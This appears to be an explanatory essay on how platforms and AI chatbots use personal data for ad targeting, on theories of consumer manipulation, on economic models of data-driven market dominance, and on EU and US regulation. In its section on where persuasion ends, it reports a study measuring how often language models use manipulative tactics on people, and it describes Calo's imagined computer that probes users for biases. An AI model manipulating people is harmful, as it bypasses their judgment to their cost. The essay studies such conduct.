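# Behavioural manipulation and unfair competition from large-scale personal data processing: where the harms lie and what regulators have done

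## How personal data is collected, used for targeting and regulated

Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person, including what a company infers about them. Google, Meta, Amazon and many smaller companies hold it on millions of people and use it to decide whom to reach, what to show them and sometimes what to charge them. Advertising pays for much of this. Advertisers in the United Kingdom spent £14 billion online in 2019, 80% of it on Google's and Meta's platforms, according to a regulator's figures cited in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024).

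Critics say that large-scale processing of personal data leads to manipulation and unfair competition. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits weaknesses in it, often unnoticed, rather than giving reasons. Competition becomes unfair, in their view, because the firms with the most data may become impossible to challenge. Sceptics answer that both harms are overstated and that the rules against them often help the largest firms. Much of the dispute depends on how the data moves and what companies do with it. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits or behaviour. Targeting is the use of a profile to choose who sees a message, which message they see, or on what terms.

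### One person's day

Dana, a fictional 34-year-old in Ohio who is thinking of taking up hiking, opens Facebook. Meta, which owns Facebook, already has the name, date of birth, email address and phone number she entered when she opened her account. It adds data about what she does on the service. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the company's software picks and orders suggested posts by predicting what users will find interesting or engage with, based partly on what they have recently followed and liked.

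When a shopper looks at walking boots on a shop's website, a tracking pixel can report which product she viewed and whether she bought it. The pixel is a small piece of code from an advertising company that the shop has built into its pages. Data that a platform receives about people's activity on other companies' sites and apps is called off-platform data. Retailers already install Meta's and Google's code, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now has its own. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) also mentions a "Conversions API". Tools of this kind let the shop's server report purchases and sign-ups ("conversions") without relying on the visitor's browser.

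Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, traced how OpenAI's pixel works. While someone uses ChatGPT, the site creates an identifier linked to their account and stores it in a browser cookie. If the same browser later opens a shop's page containing the pixel, the pixel sends OpenAI the identifier along with data about the page. Buchodi found pixels from 936 advertisers across 1,029 web addresses. The captured traffic shows that OpenAI can connect a shop visit to a ChatGPT account. How far OpenAI uses this connection to pick ads is unknown, because the selection happens on its servers.

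Phone apps do the same job with software development kits. These are ready-made components supplied by other companies, and they can send those companies usage data along with the phone's advertising identifier. Data brokers also buy or collect records from loyalty schemes, public registers and apps. They merge the records that seem to belong to the same person and sell the result, so a company that Dana has never dealt with may hold an estimate of her income.

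### Conversations with AI assistants

In the evening Dana asks Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, about easy trails nearby. Since 16 December 2025 Meta has used such chats, typed or spoken, to choose the ads and posts people see on its services. Meta (2025) gave a very similar example when it announced the change, saying that someone who chats about hiking might start to see hiking groups or ads for boots. Naidu (2025) pointed out in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that the revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell the chatbot about a user. Users cannot opt out, according to The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot*, although Meta says it does not use chats about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive topics to show ads. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*,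 checked the companies' own pages on 6 December 2026 and found that the change still did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it had expanded them to 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers and 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear below the answers on the free plan and on Go, a paid plan that costs $8 a month in the US. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system always uses the current conversation to choose ads, so a user who is looking up recipes may see an ad for meal kits. With personalisation on, it may also use past chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about health and politics and gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks.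 It also says that ads never influence the answers, though Zoltan notes that nobody outside the company can verify this.

Other companies have drawn the line in different places:

- **Microsoft** shows ads in Copilot to people without a Microsoft 365 subscription. Generic ads there use the current conversation, and personalised ones may also use chat history, saved memories and other Microsoft data, according to Microsoft.
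- **Google** already places ads in the AI answers of its search engine. It does not use chats in the separate Gemini app to show ads, and Google promises to tell users if that changes. A user who connects Google Photos to Search, however, lets Search use some of that data to personalise ads, as Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* explains.
- **Amazon** puts sponsored products into shopping chats with its Alexa assistant.
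- **Anthropic** pledged in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, and **Perplexity** phased its ads out in late 2025.

Conversations can also reach advertising companies from chatbots that show no ads, because chatbot sites contain the same trackers as other websites. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited the web versions of 42 chatbots, some of them specialised in health, law or education, using a modified browser to trace each data flow to the user action that triggered it. Twenty-one of the sites passed conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine passed on users' prompts word for word. Many also sent the user's email address, which lets a tracker link the conversation to a person. Even a title can reveal sensitive information such as a diagnosis, because it often summarises the chat.

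Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, examined nine leading assistants and found similar leaks, including screenshots. Some assistants also left the links to conversations unprotected, so a tracker could read the whole exchange. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reported that 80.8% of the outside services stayed active after users refused cookies. Both teams measured what leaves the user's device, but it is much harder to determine from outside whether the recipients use the text to target ads.

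### From a profile to an ad

Contextual advertising relies on the page, the language and the time of day, and needs no profile of the reader. A boot maker, for example, can place an ad beside an article about trails. Personalised advertising depends on data about the person. Zard distinguishes an explicit profile, built from what people disclose, from a predictive one, built from what they do. In a well-known case of predictive profiling, the US retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had told it they were pregnant and turned the pattern into a score. It then sent booklets about diapers to other customers whose shopping matched, though they had not told it they were pregnant.

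By the evening Meta can predict a good deal about Dana. When she scrolls to a free ad slot, the company holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach someone like her, as it does billions of times a day according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. The highest bid does not necessarily win. Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the formula: the advertiser's bid times the estimated action rate, plus an amount for relevance and quality. Leave out the quality term and what remains is an expected value:

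expected value = bid × predicted chance of action

With invented but plausible numbers, Dana's auction might look like this:

| Advertiser | Bid per action | Predicted chance that Dana acts | Expected value of one showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot shop | $40 per purchase | 0.05% | 2.0 cents |
| Game studio | $4 per installation | 0.3% | 1.2 cents |
| Bank | $100 per new account | 0.01% | 1.0 cent |

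The boot shop wins, although the bank bid two and a half times as much. If the auction charges the winner just enough to beat the runner-up, as many ad auctions do, the shop pays 1.2 cents for the showing, or $24 per expected purchase. Without the lunchtime visit and the chat about trails, Meta would have to use an average for people of Dana's age, say 0.01%. The boot ad would then be worth 0.4 cents, and Dana would see the game ad instead.

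The predicted chance that someone will buy after seeing the ad includes purchases that would have happened anyway. The ad's incremental effect, meaning only the behaviour it causes, is often smaller. In an auction like this, an advertiser can therefore pay a high price to reach someone who had already decided to buy. Whatever Dana does next also becomes data that improves the next prediction.

Other sellers use different combinations of factors to choose ads. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists bids, campaign goals and a quality score, while OpenAI weighs relevance against bids. On many independent websites, an exchange runs the auction in a process called real-time bidding. The exchange sends details of the page and the visitor to many potential bidders at once, so even losing bidders may receive some of the visitor's data.

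### Reaching, showing and charging

Companies put profiles to three uses, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

The first is choosing whom to reach. Suppose Dana once gave the boot shop her email address. The shop can upload its customer list to an advertising platform, which looks for matching accounts. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) found that advertisers can do this on ChatGPT with email addresses, phone numbers or a phone's advertising identifier. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), OpenAI told Cox that a list needs at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can target the people on it. Advertisers can use smaller lists only to exclude people, and they never learn who matched. OpenAI's description of its ads as drawing on "information that stays within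 ChatGPT" is incomplete, since the shop's list comes from outside.

Once the platform can reach Dana, it still has to choose an advertiser, a version of the ad and the posts around it. It might show her a picture of a mountain and show a more anxious customer a warning about sprained ankles.

The last use is personalised pricing, called surveillance pricing in US laws, which means charging people different prices for the same thing based on their personal data. The boot shop might quote Dana the full $160 and offer 15% off to a visitor whose profile suggests hesitation. The price the customer pays is separate from the 1.2 cents the shop paid in the auction.

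### Four bodies of law

If Dana had lived in Lyon, Meta would not have used her chat with Meta AI to choose her ads, and ChatGPT would have based its ads on her current conversation, language and rough location. The most likely reason is European data protection law. It is one of four bodies of law that apply, and a single practice can fall under several of them.

Data protection law governs whether a company may use personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, every use needs one of six lawful bases, including consent, the performance of a contract and the company's legitimate interests. One service can rely on several bases. In Gemini, Google cites contract for answering questions, legitimate interests for improving its products and consent for certain features such as Memory. Meta has changed the lawful basis for its ads more than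 once. Consent counts only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation. They can order a company to stop processing data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but some states let residents refuse targeted advertising. OpenAI offers that choice for the identifiers and browsing data it shares with partners to promote its own products.

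EU competition law allows a company to be dominant, meaning it has enough market power to act largely independently of rivals and customers, but forbids it to abuse that position. Abuse can be exclusionary, shutting rivals out, or exploitative, imposing unfair prices or terms on customers or users. The European Commission and national competition authorities can order a company to change its conduct, fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover and, in rare cases, require it to sell part of its business. In the United States the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) bring cases against monopolies, and courts can impose similar remedies. American law covers exclusionary conduct, but a monopolist does not break it simply by charging high prices.

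Consumer law governs how businesses treat their customers. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices, and others that distort the decisions of an average consumer or an average member of a group that the business targets. It can cover dark patterns, which are interface designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. National authorities and courts can stop a practice and impose fines. The Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026, but the EU has not yet adopted it. In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can order a company to stop, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence unless the company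 also broke a more specific rule.

Platform rules are the newest of the four. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission designates the largest platforms as gatekeepers, which must follow a list of duties, such as obtaining consent before combining personal data from separate services. The Commission does not have to prove dominance or harm in each case, and it can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets out online platforms' duties to their users and the public, bans them from targeting ads by profiling minors or by using sensitive data such as health or religion. It also requires the very largest platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling. The Commission supervises these platforms, national regulators supervise most of the others, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

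## The case that data-driven targeting manipulates people

Showing Dana a boot ad because she has been looking at boots may help her. Those who say targeting manipulates her have to explain why companies would use the same data against her. Their argument predates most of the technology, and its first full version did not involve personal data.

### Why sellers would exploit biases

By the late 1990s psychologists had spent decades documenting systematic errors of judgment, such as overrating dangers that come easily to mind and feeling a loss more keenly than an equal gain. In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, Hanson and Kysar (1999) argued that their fellow legal scholars treated each bias as a fixed quantity to add to an economic model and missed that sellers can trigger or strengthen biases. They defined manipulation as the use of cognitive biases to influence people's perceptions and,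 through them, their behaviour.

Competition then spreads the practice. Suppose two firms sell the same ladder, and one finds that a picture of a laughing family on the box makes buyers underestimate the risk of a fall. Buyers will pay more for its ladder, so the other firm has to copy the picture or lose sales. The economist Milton Friedman had defended the assumption that people act rationally by pointing to expert billiards players, who play as if they knew the physics. Hanson and Kysar used the same reasoning against that assumption, arguing that the firms that survive will behave as if they had mastered the research on bias, even if they have never read any psychology.

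This gave Hanson and Kysar an answer to two objections. The first was that researchers could not say whether consumers overestimate or underestimate product risks overall, because different biases have opposite effects. They replied that sellers will pick out the biases that make a product look safer. The second was that laboratory experiments put people in artificial situations. They replied that shops are artificial too, and that the companies arranging the shelves have stronger financial motives than any psychologist.

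Hanson and Kysar's evidence was weaker than their logic. They reported that shelving Campbell's soup out of alphabetical order raised sales by 6%, and in a companion article they surveyed supermarkets, petrol stations and, at greatest length, the cigarette industry. They conceded that such examples were anecdotal.

*Nudging in an Evolving Marketplace*, a paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. It argues that the practices that survive competition tend to reduce bias, because businesses lose customers they fail to satisfy. Which side is right probably depends on how soon buyers notice that a purchase was bad for them. Someone who buys a bad sandwich can go elsewhere the next day, but a smoker may not learn of the harm for thirty years.

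### Finding each person's weakness

A supermarket has to show every shopper the same soup shelf. Calo (2014) argued in *Digital Market Manipulation* that this limit was disappearing. People increasingly shop through devices and pages that someone else has designed, so a seller can record what each of them does, change what each of them sees and approach them at any hour.

Calo describes how a company could search its records for customers' weaknesses. Ideally, it would work out what a rational customer would do and look through millions of transactions for departures from that. He concedes that this is probably infeasible, because a sensible choice for one person is a foolish one for another. But the company can instead look for moments when a customer behaved unusually and the company profited, note the circumstances, and wait for them to recur. It doesn't need to know why the pattern exists.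 If people pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, a jeweller can advertise after power cuts.

The company can also fit the pitch to the person. In one of Calo's examples, an ad calls a toothpaste "best selling" when the viewer tends to follow the crowd and adds "while supplies last" when the viewer worries about missing out. Researchers call this persuasion profiling. Most advertising at the time instead tried to match the right product to the right person. Calo also imagined a computer that says it tends to be optimistic and asks whether the user is too. It would use people's tendency to return a confidence to find out whether they have another bias, optimism. This was a thought experiment in 2014, but people now tell chatbots such things unprompted, and some of those chatbots carry ads.

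Calo accepts the objection that salespeople have always sized up their customers, and he agrees that mass marketing has long been systematic. But he considers the combination new, and calls it the "systemization of the personal". A salesperson can read one customer at a time and cannot rebuild the shop around her. Calo admitted that he was partly speculating about whether companies would do this. The early signs he cited included a patent application for ads designed with the help of behavioural economics, and the trade in "sucker lists" of vulnerable people. Only experiments can show how much such tailoring changes what people buy.

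### Making predictions come true

Shoshana Zuboff argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that platforms turn records of behaviour into predictions, sell those predictions to business customers, and make them more certain by intervening in the behaviour itself.

Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, put her claim in statistical terms. A prediction error is the difference between what happens and what the model predicted. Data scientists normally try to reduce it by improving the prediction, but a platform that controls what people see can also reduce it by changing what they do. Suppose a platform predicts that 100 users will buy boots this week, and 60 are on course to do so. If its reminders lead 30 of the other 40 to buy, its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, even though its model has not improved.

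This can hurt the platform's customers as well as its users. Shmueli and Tafti give the example of a company with a stress-reduction app that wants to identify people at high risk so it can help them. A platform that cares only about accurate predictions does best if those people become ill. Shmueli and Tafti worked out what such a strategy would do, but offered no new evidence that platforms follow it.

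The incentive to push people towards predicted behaviour is also less general than Zuboff suggests, because it exists only where someone rewards accurate predictions for their own sake. The boot shop in Dana's auction bids for purchases, so Meta gains from making a purchase more likely, whether or not it had predicted one. Zard, who considers manipulation the most serious concern about behavioural advertising, objects instead that Zuboff's theory stays at the level of political economy and gives policymakers no practical tools.

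### When data helps users and when it hurts them

Influencing people's behaviour can be good for them. For example, the same data could steer Dana towards boots that last. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out when this influence is harmful.

In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good or bad, and she learns which by using it. Some of the bad ones are also "glossy", meaning they show no sign of being bad until the gloss fades. Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind products such as mobile games with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins. The user knows that gloss exists and draws correct conclusions from her own experience. The platform charges exactly what she expects the product to be worth. Its data show which products will look glossy to someone like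 her, but not which are good, and she does not realise that the platform has this information.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Dana can subscribe to either of two games for the next 12 months. A good game is worth $6 a month to her, and a bad one is worth nothing. She thinks each game is equally likely to be good or bad, and she knows that half of all bad games are glossy. A bad game that isn't glossy disappoints her within a month.

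For the first month she will pay $3, half of $6. If nothing disappoints her, the game is either good (a 50% chance at the start) or glossy (25%), so her confidence that it is good rises to two-thirds and the price rises to $4. The platform can see that one game is plain and the other is glossy, and therefore bad. If the first game it offers disappoints her, the platform switches her to the other.

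| How long gloss lasts | Game offered first | Platform's expected revenue | Dana's expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Plain | $48.00 | $0.00 |
| One month | Glossy | $44.67 | –$4.67 |
| All year | Plain | $46.67 | +$1.33 |
| All year | Glossy | $47.00 | –$47.00 |

When gloss lasts only a month, a bad game will have disappointed Dana by the end of the second month. A game that hasn't disappointed her by then must be good, so the platform can charge the full $6 from the third month on. It therefore wants her to find a good game quickly, and it offers the plain one. When gloss lasts all year, the glossy game never disappoints her, and she keeps paying $4 a month for something worthless. The platform prefers the glossy game in this case because the plain one might disappoint her, and the price would then fall back to $3. That choice earns the platform only 33 cents more but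 leaves Dana $48.33 worse off.

Without the data, the platform would have to choose at random. Compared with random choice, the data save Dana $2.33 on average when gloss lasts a month and cost her $24.17 when it lasts all year. In the full model, gloss fades at a random moment and later payments count for less, but the pattern is the same. The platform gains from the data whether gloss fades fast or slowly, while users gain on average only if it fades fast enough and lose if it fades slowly enough.

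A wider choice of products can leave users worse off. With Dana's numbers, each game has a 25% chance of being glossy, so a catalogue of two contains at least one glossy game 44% of the time and a catalogue of ten 94% of the time. When gloss lasts, the platform needs only one glossy game. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding products lowers users' welfare if gloss is long-lived, the catalogue is already large enough and users have little idea beforehand which products are better.

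The argument depends largely on the assumption that users do not know what the platform knows. If they did, they could treat any offer other than the product they already rated highest as a trick, and the platform could no longer profit from its data. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether people would stay naive as they got used to such platforms. They also model a single platform, so no rival can win users over by warning them. They do not measure how long a product's gloss lasts in any real market, which determines whether data help or harm users.

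### Which misperceptions a seller would create

The platform in that model exploits false impressions that it did not create. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) asked which false impressions a seller would create if it could use ads to raise any chosen person's willingness to pay, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the increase.

In their main example, scaled to dollars, the values people place on a product are spread evenly between $0 and $100. A monopolist that does not advertise charges $50. With advertising, it charges about $57 if its ads must affect everyone equally, and about $82 if it can target each person individually. The seller spends nothing on people who would pay $82 anyway or on those who would cost too much to persuade. It targets the people in between, who by the example's arithmetic value the product at roughly $18 to $82, and raises the amount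 each is willing to pay to exactly the asking price.

Someone who thought the product was worth $30 now pays $82 for it. Keen buyers also lose, because they would have paid $50 without the ads. If the seller also controls what people can learn about the product, its best plan is what Dai and Koh call "no information and all hype", in which buyers never find out how well the product suits them.

Dai and Koh also show that the same tool could help buyers. Someone acting on buyers' behalf could choose ads that lead the monopolist to cut its price to about $27, though a seller that controls its own ads has no reason to do this. The model assumes a precision that real advertisers may not have. A harder problem is whether to measure losses by what buyers thought the product was worth before or after they saw the ads. The losses above use the earlier valuation. If an ad makes wearing a perfume feel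 glamorous, the buyer may really get $82 worth of pleasure from it, and on that view she has lost nothing.

### Where persuasion ends

Saying that the perfume ad manipulated her therefore requires a definition that does not rest on prices. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, start from the usual contrast between bypassing people's judgment and giving them reasons to weigh. A true statement can still bypass judgment. After a public outcry over diet pills containing the stimulant ephedra, some manufacturers labelled their pills "ephedra-free", although these had never contained any. *Power and dignity* (2024), a thesis by Zardiashvili, who also wrote the Zard article, cites the label as a way of making a product seem less risky.

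Hanson and Kysar define manipulation as the use of biases to influence people, a definition that is easy to apply but covers too much. It includes the $9.99 price tag, the smell of baking that cookie shops pump into shopping malls, and a health campaign that tells one patient's story because statistics don't move people. Calo argues that the law should step in only where the interests of the company and the consumer clearly diverge. This would exclude the health campaign, as well as a website that enlarges its text for people with poor eyesight. But buyers and sellers always disagree about the price, so their interests diverge to some extent in every sale. Calo's test is more useful for picking out the cases that deserve attention than for defining manipulation.

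Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum thought that manipulation must be hidden. In a 2019 article, which Zardiashvili quotes, they defined online manipulation as using information technology "to covertly influence another person's decision-making". They compared the internet to a pair of glasses, because people look through it and forget that it is there, but someone else can rearrange the internet while they look. This definition explains why few people object to a slogan like Coca-Cola's "the real thing", since viewers know that it is advertising and discount it.

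Covertness alone is also too broad a test, because shoppers rarely notice background music either. Zardiashvili therefore adds that the hidden influence must target a weakness in the person's decision-making. Others might object that the definition is too narrow because it excludes open manipulation, such as a friend's guilt-tripping or a shop's countdown clock. Its defenders can reply that the message may be visible while the method is hidden. Dana can read "while supplies last", but she cannot see that a system chose those words because she gives in to them. This reply works for personalised ads but not for the guilt-tripping friend, whose victim may know exactly what is going on. Secrecy makes manipulation easier, but it does not seem essential.

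Accounts of manipulation differ on whether it must be intended. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as deliberate, which is hard to apply to advertising software that tries thousands of messages and keeps the ones that sell, because nobody may have decided to exploit anything. Hanson and Kysar did not require intent, and their argument from competition would be much weaker if they had. But without any such condition, a shop assistant who misplaces the soup by accident would count as a manipulator. One possible solution is to consider why the practice continues. If a company keeps a message because it sells, and it sells by exploiting a weakness, the company can fairly be held responsible even if nobody there understood the mechanism. This is hard to prove, because sales figures look the same whether a message informed its readers or played on their fears.

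Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong done to someone by an attempt to bypass their judgment, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. Posner (2016), in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, wants the law to deal only with harmful results. He argues that the law gives no remedy for a fraud that hurt nobody and should treat manipulation the same way. The EU's AI Act similarly bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

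A regulator who counts manipulative tactics and one who measures harm could reach opposite verdicts on the same system. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often an AI model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour.

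## The case that data gives dominant platforms an unfair advantage

A company can do harm with personal data even if its ads persuade hardly anyone. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, in *How to destroy surveillance capitalism?* (2020), replied to Zuboff that the big platforms threaten people's freedom because they are monopolies. He thought she had taken the companies' claims to advertisers at face value, and wrote that critics who distrust everything else Google and Facebook say about themselves still believe those claims.

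### Monopoly or mind control

Doctorow sees most targeting as a cheap way to find people who already want something, like advertising diapers near a maternity ward. He accepts that some tricks get around people's judgment, but says they wear off as every company copies them. Zynga's game FarmVille absorbed huge numbers of Facebook users, but Zynga had lost half its users by 2013, two years after its peak.

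Dominance has longer-lasting effects than manipulation, and Doctorow concludes that its impact "far exceeds the impact of manipulation". About 90% of web searches go through Google. If its top results give the length of the Brooklyn Bridge as 5,800 feet (the true figure is 5,989), most people who look it up will believe that. They have no reason to doubt the answer, so nobody needs to exploit a bias to convince them. If several search engines were popular, many people would see a different answer.

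The two diagnoses call for different remedies. Summarising his book in Boing Boing (2020), Doctorow says Zuboff considers the platforms' advantage permanent and thinks break-ups can't remove it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How can we fight back against surveillance capitalism*, Doctorow wants regulators to block mergers, make platforms work with rival services and, above all, break the platforms up. He doesn't think charging users would help much. Apple's customers pay, and Apple still decides which apps they can install.

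The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, wrote "I think it's both" about whether the problem is surveillance or monopoly. Economic models of manipulation give his view some support, since the platform in Acemoglu and colleagues' model and the seller in Dai and Koh's have no competitors.

Doctorow says less about whether data creates monopolies. He blames them on weak antitrust enforcement, pointing out that Google built a search engine and an email service but bought Android, YouTube and most of its other successes. He also suggests that platforms collect so much data because it goes stale quickly, which would make an old stockpile a poor defence against rivals. The claim that data itself shuts rivals out therefore needs other support.

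### How a small lead becomes a monopoly

That argument starts from the data feedback loop, in which more users give a company more data, the data improves the service, and the better service attracts more users. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, modelled two firms that compete in this way. Each firm's revenue is proportional to its number of users, as it would be for a free service that sells ads. The firms take turns to invest in quality, and an improvement costs less for the firm that had more users in the previous period:

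cost of improvement = γx²/2 + αx(1 − market share)

Here x is the size of the improvement, γ is how hard the service is to improve, and α is how much user data helps. An improvement of 0.1 wins 5% of the market.

Suppose the whole market is worth $100 million a period, with γ = 1 and α = 0.4, values that Prüfer and Schottmüller use in an illustration. A firm with 10% of the users has to spend $4.1 million to win another 5%, and those users bring in $5 million a period. The leader, left with 85%, can win them back for $1.1 million, so the smaller firm has made $0.9 million and can't count on a second period. If α is 0.5 or more, a firm with no users loses money on even the smallest improvement.

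Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, if the two firms compete for long enough, almost any initial difference in quality ends with one firm dominating the market, which economists call tipping. Both firms then largely stop improving. The loser gives up because the leader could match any improvement more cheaply, and the leader has no reason to spend money beating a rival that has given up. The leader's data remains a barrier to entry. In a version of the model where quality decays over time, the leader keeps investing, but only a little. Users of a free service would see it stagnate, with no price rise to alert them.

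The same logic puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A newcomer that is no better at innovating than the incumbent can win only if it takes more than half the market as soon as it launches. Even a newcomer with better technology may sensibly stay out of the market or sell itself to the incumbent. A sale combines the newcomer's technology with the incumbent's data, but it leaves the incumbent without a competitor.

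The result depends on the assumption that quality can rise without limit. Aircraft makers also get better with experience, but their costs eventually stop falling, so a smaller maker can catch up. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that a smaller company could similarly catch up in their model if quality had a ceiling. The result therefore depends on whether a company that already has a great deal of data still gains from having more.

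### Common and rare searches

Search engines learn which results are good partly by counting clicks. Suppose a leader gets 90% of searches and a rival gets 10%. For a certain search, 30% of the people who see a particular page in the results click on it. Each engine has to estimate this figure from its own users. The typical size of the error, called the standard error, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), where n is the number of times the engine has received that search.

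| Times people make the search | Searches the leader sees | Leader's standard error | Searches the rival sees | Rival's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.15 points | 10,000 | 0.46 points |
| 50 | 45 | 6.8 points | 5 | 20.5 points |

The rival's error is three times the leader's in both rows because it has a ninth of the data. This makes no practical difference for the common search, since both engines can estimate the click rate to within a percentage point. For the rare search, the rival can learn almost nothing about the click rate from its data.

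Suppose there is also a second page, which only 20% of people click on. Each engine ranks the two pages by the clicks it has counted and breaks ties at random, and clicks on one page do not affect clicks on the other. Both engines will almost always rank the pages correctly for the common search. For the rare search, the leader will put the worse page first about 14% of the time and the rival about 36% of the time. If people make the rare search 50 times a year, the rival needs nine years to receive as many of these searches as the leader receives in one, and by then the best page may have changed.

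A leading search engine's extra data therefore helps it most with unusual searches. How much this protects the leader from rivals depends on how common such searches are and whether rivals can learn to handle them in other ways, such as from the text of the pages or from similar searches. Both questions need evidence from real search engines.

### When a challenger can catch up

Many data advantages don't last. *Is knowledge power?*, by Hagiu and Wright, gives the example of Nest, which made the first smart thermostats. A thermostat soon learns what temperatures its owner likes, so Nest's head start in data did not stop Honeywell and ecobee from competing with it. Speech-recognition software once had to be trained on each user's voice. Researchers then trained better systems on existing databases, and many companies could offer the software. Rivals can also copy an improvement they can see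 without having the data that led to it. Hagiu and Wright expect data to protect a company best where rare cases matter, such as an odd search query or a dust storm in front of a self-driving car.

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) sets out a formal model in which firms compete on price and a firm with less data can win. Suppose an established app is worth $10 a month to each user, and more data would not improve it. A new app is worth only $8, but a month of user data would raise that to $13. Both cost the same to run. The newcomer can win every user by charging $2 below cost for the first month, and from then on it can charge $3 above cost. The incumbent won't match the first month's loss because it would learn nothing from the extra users.

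Newcomers have less scope to compete on price against the services at the centre of the dispute. Hagiu and Wright assume that costs are high enough to keep prices above zero, but Google Search is already free, so a newcomer can't undercut it without paying people to search. Otherwise, the newcomer would have to offer a better service from the start, which is hard without data.

The advantage also depends on whom the data helps. If one user's data improves the service only for that user, as with a thermostat, existing customers become reluctant to leave, but rivals can still compete for new ones. The leader also has an advantage in winning new customers if the data improves the service for everybody, as with traffic predictions. When data improves a service in both ways, people want to choose the one they expect others to choose, because they will be reluctant to leave it later and want it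 to keep improving. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this effect, even though switching to Microsoft's Bing costs nothing.

In the simpler versions of Hagiu and Wright's model, which have only one of the two kinds of learning, the firm that creates the most value overall wins. A leader's data advantage is then no more unfair than a better factory. But an inferior service can win when people have to guess what others will choose and their guesses favour it. The firms in the model also do not decide how much to spend on research, so it cannot rule out the stagnation that Prüfer and Schottmüller describe.

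### Using data from one market in another

A company that dominates one market may be able to use its data to enter another. Prüfer and Schottmüller call two markets connected if user data from one makes it cheaper to improve quality in the other. For example, a publisher of paper maps doesn't find out where its readers get lost, whereas a company with a popular search engine knows what people look for and where. Once that company enters the map market, it also collects data there, which can improve its search engine. Prüfer and Schottmüller expect a "domino effect", in which the company moves from market to market. The best defence for a firm already in one of those markets is to make its product so good beforehand that entry would be unprofitable.

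Even a large quantity of data may not help a platform, though, if the data isn't relevant. The start-up x.ai built an assistant that arranged meetings by email. Google had vast numbers of emails and calendar entries, but x.ai's founder, Dennis Mortensen, said Google had no useful data for building such an assistant. Google's records did not show how people reply when a software agent proposes a time, and x.ai had to collect those replies itself.

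A platform may also compete with businesses that sell through it. Doctorow says independent developers accuse Apple of watching which apps succeed in its store and then launching its own versions, and the European Commission has pursued Amazon over its use of sellers' data. If a seller spends $20,000 to try out each new product and one in ten succeeds, it has to earn $200,000 from each success to break even. A platform that can see everyone's sales can copy the success and skip the nine failures, so it can charge a price at which the seller loses money. Shoppers get a cheaper product now, but sellers have less reason to try new ones. Supermarkets do something similar with their own brands, although a supplier can usually sell through several chains.

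### Making sellers pay to reach their customers

A platform can profit from what it knows without copying its sellers. *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2023) models a monopoly platform that knows better than its users which products would suit them. Sellers pay the platform an advertising budget, and it shows each user the one product from those sellers that suits her best.

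Suppose Dana's best match is a boot made by Ridge. She knows how the platform chooses, so when it shows her the Ridge boot, she expects it to be her best match. If looking further takes even a little effort, she won't bother, and Ridge doesn't have to compete with other boot makers for her. But if Ridge refuses to pay the platform, it shows her another maker's boot and she never considers Ridge. This threat lets the platform keep most of the value it creates by matching people with products.

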